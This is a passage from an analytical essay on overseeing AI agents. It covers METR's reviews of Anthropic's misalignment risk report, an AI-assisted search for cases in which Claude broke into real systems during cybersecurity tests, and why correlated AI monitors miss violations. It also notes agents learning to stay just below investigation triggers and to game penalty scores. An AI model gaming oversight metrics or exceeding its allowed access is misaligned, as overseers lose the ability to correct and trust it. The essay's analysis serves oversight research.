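The collusion score has a bigger problem. It measures how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, and the monitoring program tracked the same two things, so firms had a reason to improve their score even if customers gained nothing. The score can also be wrong about harm. Lin and colleagues' firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm did this with a different main product, 85 units of each product would be on sale at $57.50, less than the $63 that customers pay when the firms compete. The score would still class this as severe collusion. The experiment is good evidence that models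 respond to penalties, but weaker evidence that customers would benefit.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that a two-firm market leaves out contracts, hidden information and new competitors, and that firms may learn to stay just inside fixed limits. Landlords who raised their rents together would keep the same market shares, so a measure of dominance would not detect this, though the program also looks for firms that change their output in step.

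Such a system would need an operator with access to everyone's sales data and the power to take their money. An online marketplace could already impose it on its sellers, but two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road have no such operator, so a legislature would have to create one.

### Changing what institutions aim for

Fines can't help much if the institution itself has the wrong goal. Edelman and colleagues therefore want "full-stack alignment", which means redesigning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. One of those colleagues, David Duvenaud, also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment".

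Their main example is a social network. A user wants meaningful contact with other people. The recommendation software records this as time spent on the site, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each step loses information about what the user wanted, until the measures no longer distinguish a person who can't stop scrolling from one who is happily talking to friends. In the hospital, the goal of protecting nurses in an epidemic had similarly been reduced to a supplier's record of delivering on time.

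Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how institutions record what people want. A list of preferences shows what someone chose but not why, and written principles can be so vague that they fail in situations nobody foresaw. The researchers propose "thick models of value", which are structured records of the reasons behind a value and its connections to other values. If the hospital had recorded that it wanted reliable suppliers so that staff would have gloves in an emergency, an assistant might have recognised that a warehouse full of gloves was relevant, even though it earned no points in the score.

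Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to addressing the cause of the glove shortage, which began with the way the hospital budgeted. It is also the furthest from use. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Boards, finance ministries and voters would have to change what they reward, and Edelman and colleagues themselves complain that democratic institutions take years or decades to renegotiate anything. People would also have to agree on which wishes count as values and which are addictions or passing fashions, and whoever decided this would have considerable power over everyone else.

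### Can a developer vouch for its own models?

An AI developer should find oversight easier than a health ministry would, because the developer trained the models, keeps records of what they do inside the company, and can switch them off. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

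On 20 October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

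None of this shows that the models were misaligned. But the reassurance is short-lived, because it depends on limits that each new model may not have. The findings also suggest that it is hard to rule out that a model has an unintended goal of its own, even for a company that can inspect the model and its training.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much better access for two assessments it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI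 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

Readers therefore have to take much of the second assessment on trust. METR also has no legal power to enter a company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of AI agents used inside the four companies, but each could have declined.

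### Cost, under competition

Every proposal makes honest operators slower or poorer than rivals who ignore it. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents that run careful checks to cost more and respond more slowly, so customers may choose careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. Certificates will help only if buyers care about harm to others, as when a hospital saves money on gloves and this leaves the next town short.

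Reviewing a small decision costs more relative to its value than reviewing a large one. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each case, a review costs $10. That is 0.02 per cent of a $50,000 equipment order but twice the value of a $5 trade between two agents. Overseers will therefore want to review only large decisions, and firms will have a reason to split large decisions into small ones to avoid review.

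A rule that binds all competitors would remove most of this disadvantage, but only where the rule applies, as in Critch's story. Kulveit and colleagues add that people gain more from evading a restriction when it costs more money, and they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. They may be too pessimistic about rules that cost very little, such as requirements to keep records. Exchanges already keep records while handling enormous volumes of trade.

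### The danger of watching everything

A ledger of everything AI agents do would also record much of what the people they work for do. If assistants book people's medical appointments, answer their letters and do their shopping, anyone who can read the ledger can see all of this. A government could use it to find its critics, and an employer could use it to find out who had contacted a union.

Publishing records can harm customers too. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, probably because each company could now see whether its rivals were undercutting it. Pricing software would use such a list much faster than a concrete company could.

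Restricting access helps with both problems, but it also makes unfair rules harder to challenge, as Dutch parents found when even officials could not see the reasons for a risk score. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the exact triggers for an investigation hidden and to change them often, since agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead publish every rule and penalty in advance. A reasonable compromise, roughly what tax authorities already do, would be to publish what counts as a violation and who can appeal, and to keep secret only which transactions the overseer will check.

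### Overseers that run on AI

Anthropic's investigations show why overseers come to depend on AI. In July 2026 the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR.

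The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read those 9.2 million, and about 4,000 years to read all 481 million. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring if Claude is good at recognising its own misconduct. Anthropic's risk report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

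Using several AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 per cent of violations. If a second reviewer also misses 10 per cent but its errors are unrelated to the first's, only 1 per cent of violations will get past both. If the second tends to make the same mistakes and misses 80 per cent of what the first missed, 8 per cent will get past both, so the second adds little. The manager called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper it supervised, had this weakness.

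Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and having each record a judgement before seeing the others'. This takes little effort, but models from different companies may still share training data and errors. Overseers can also plant known violations among the records and count how many the reviewers find. The count is a fair guide to how well reviewers detect the kinds of misconduct that people thought to plant, but not kinds that nobody has imagined.
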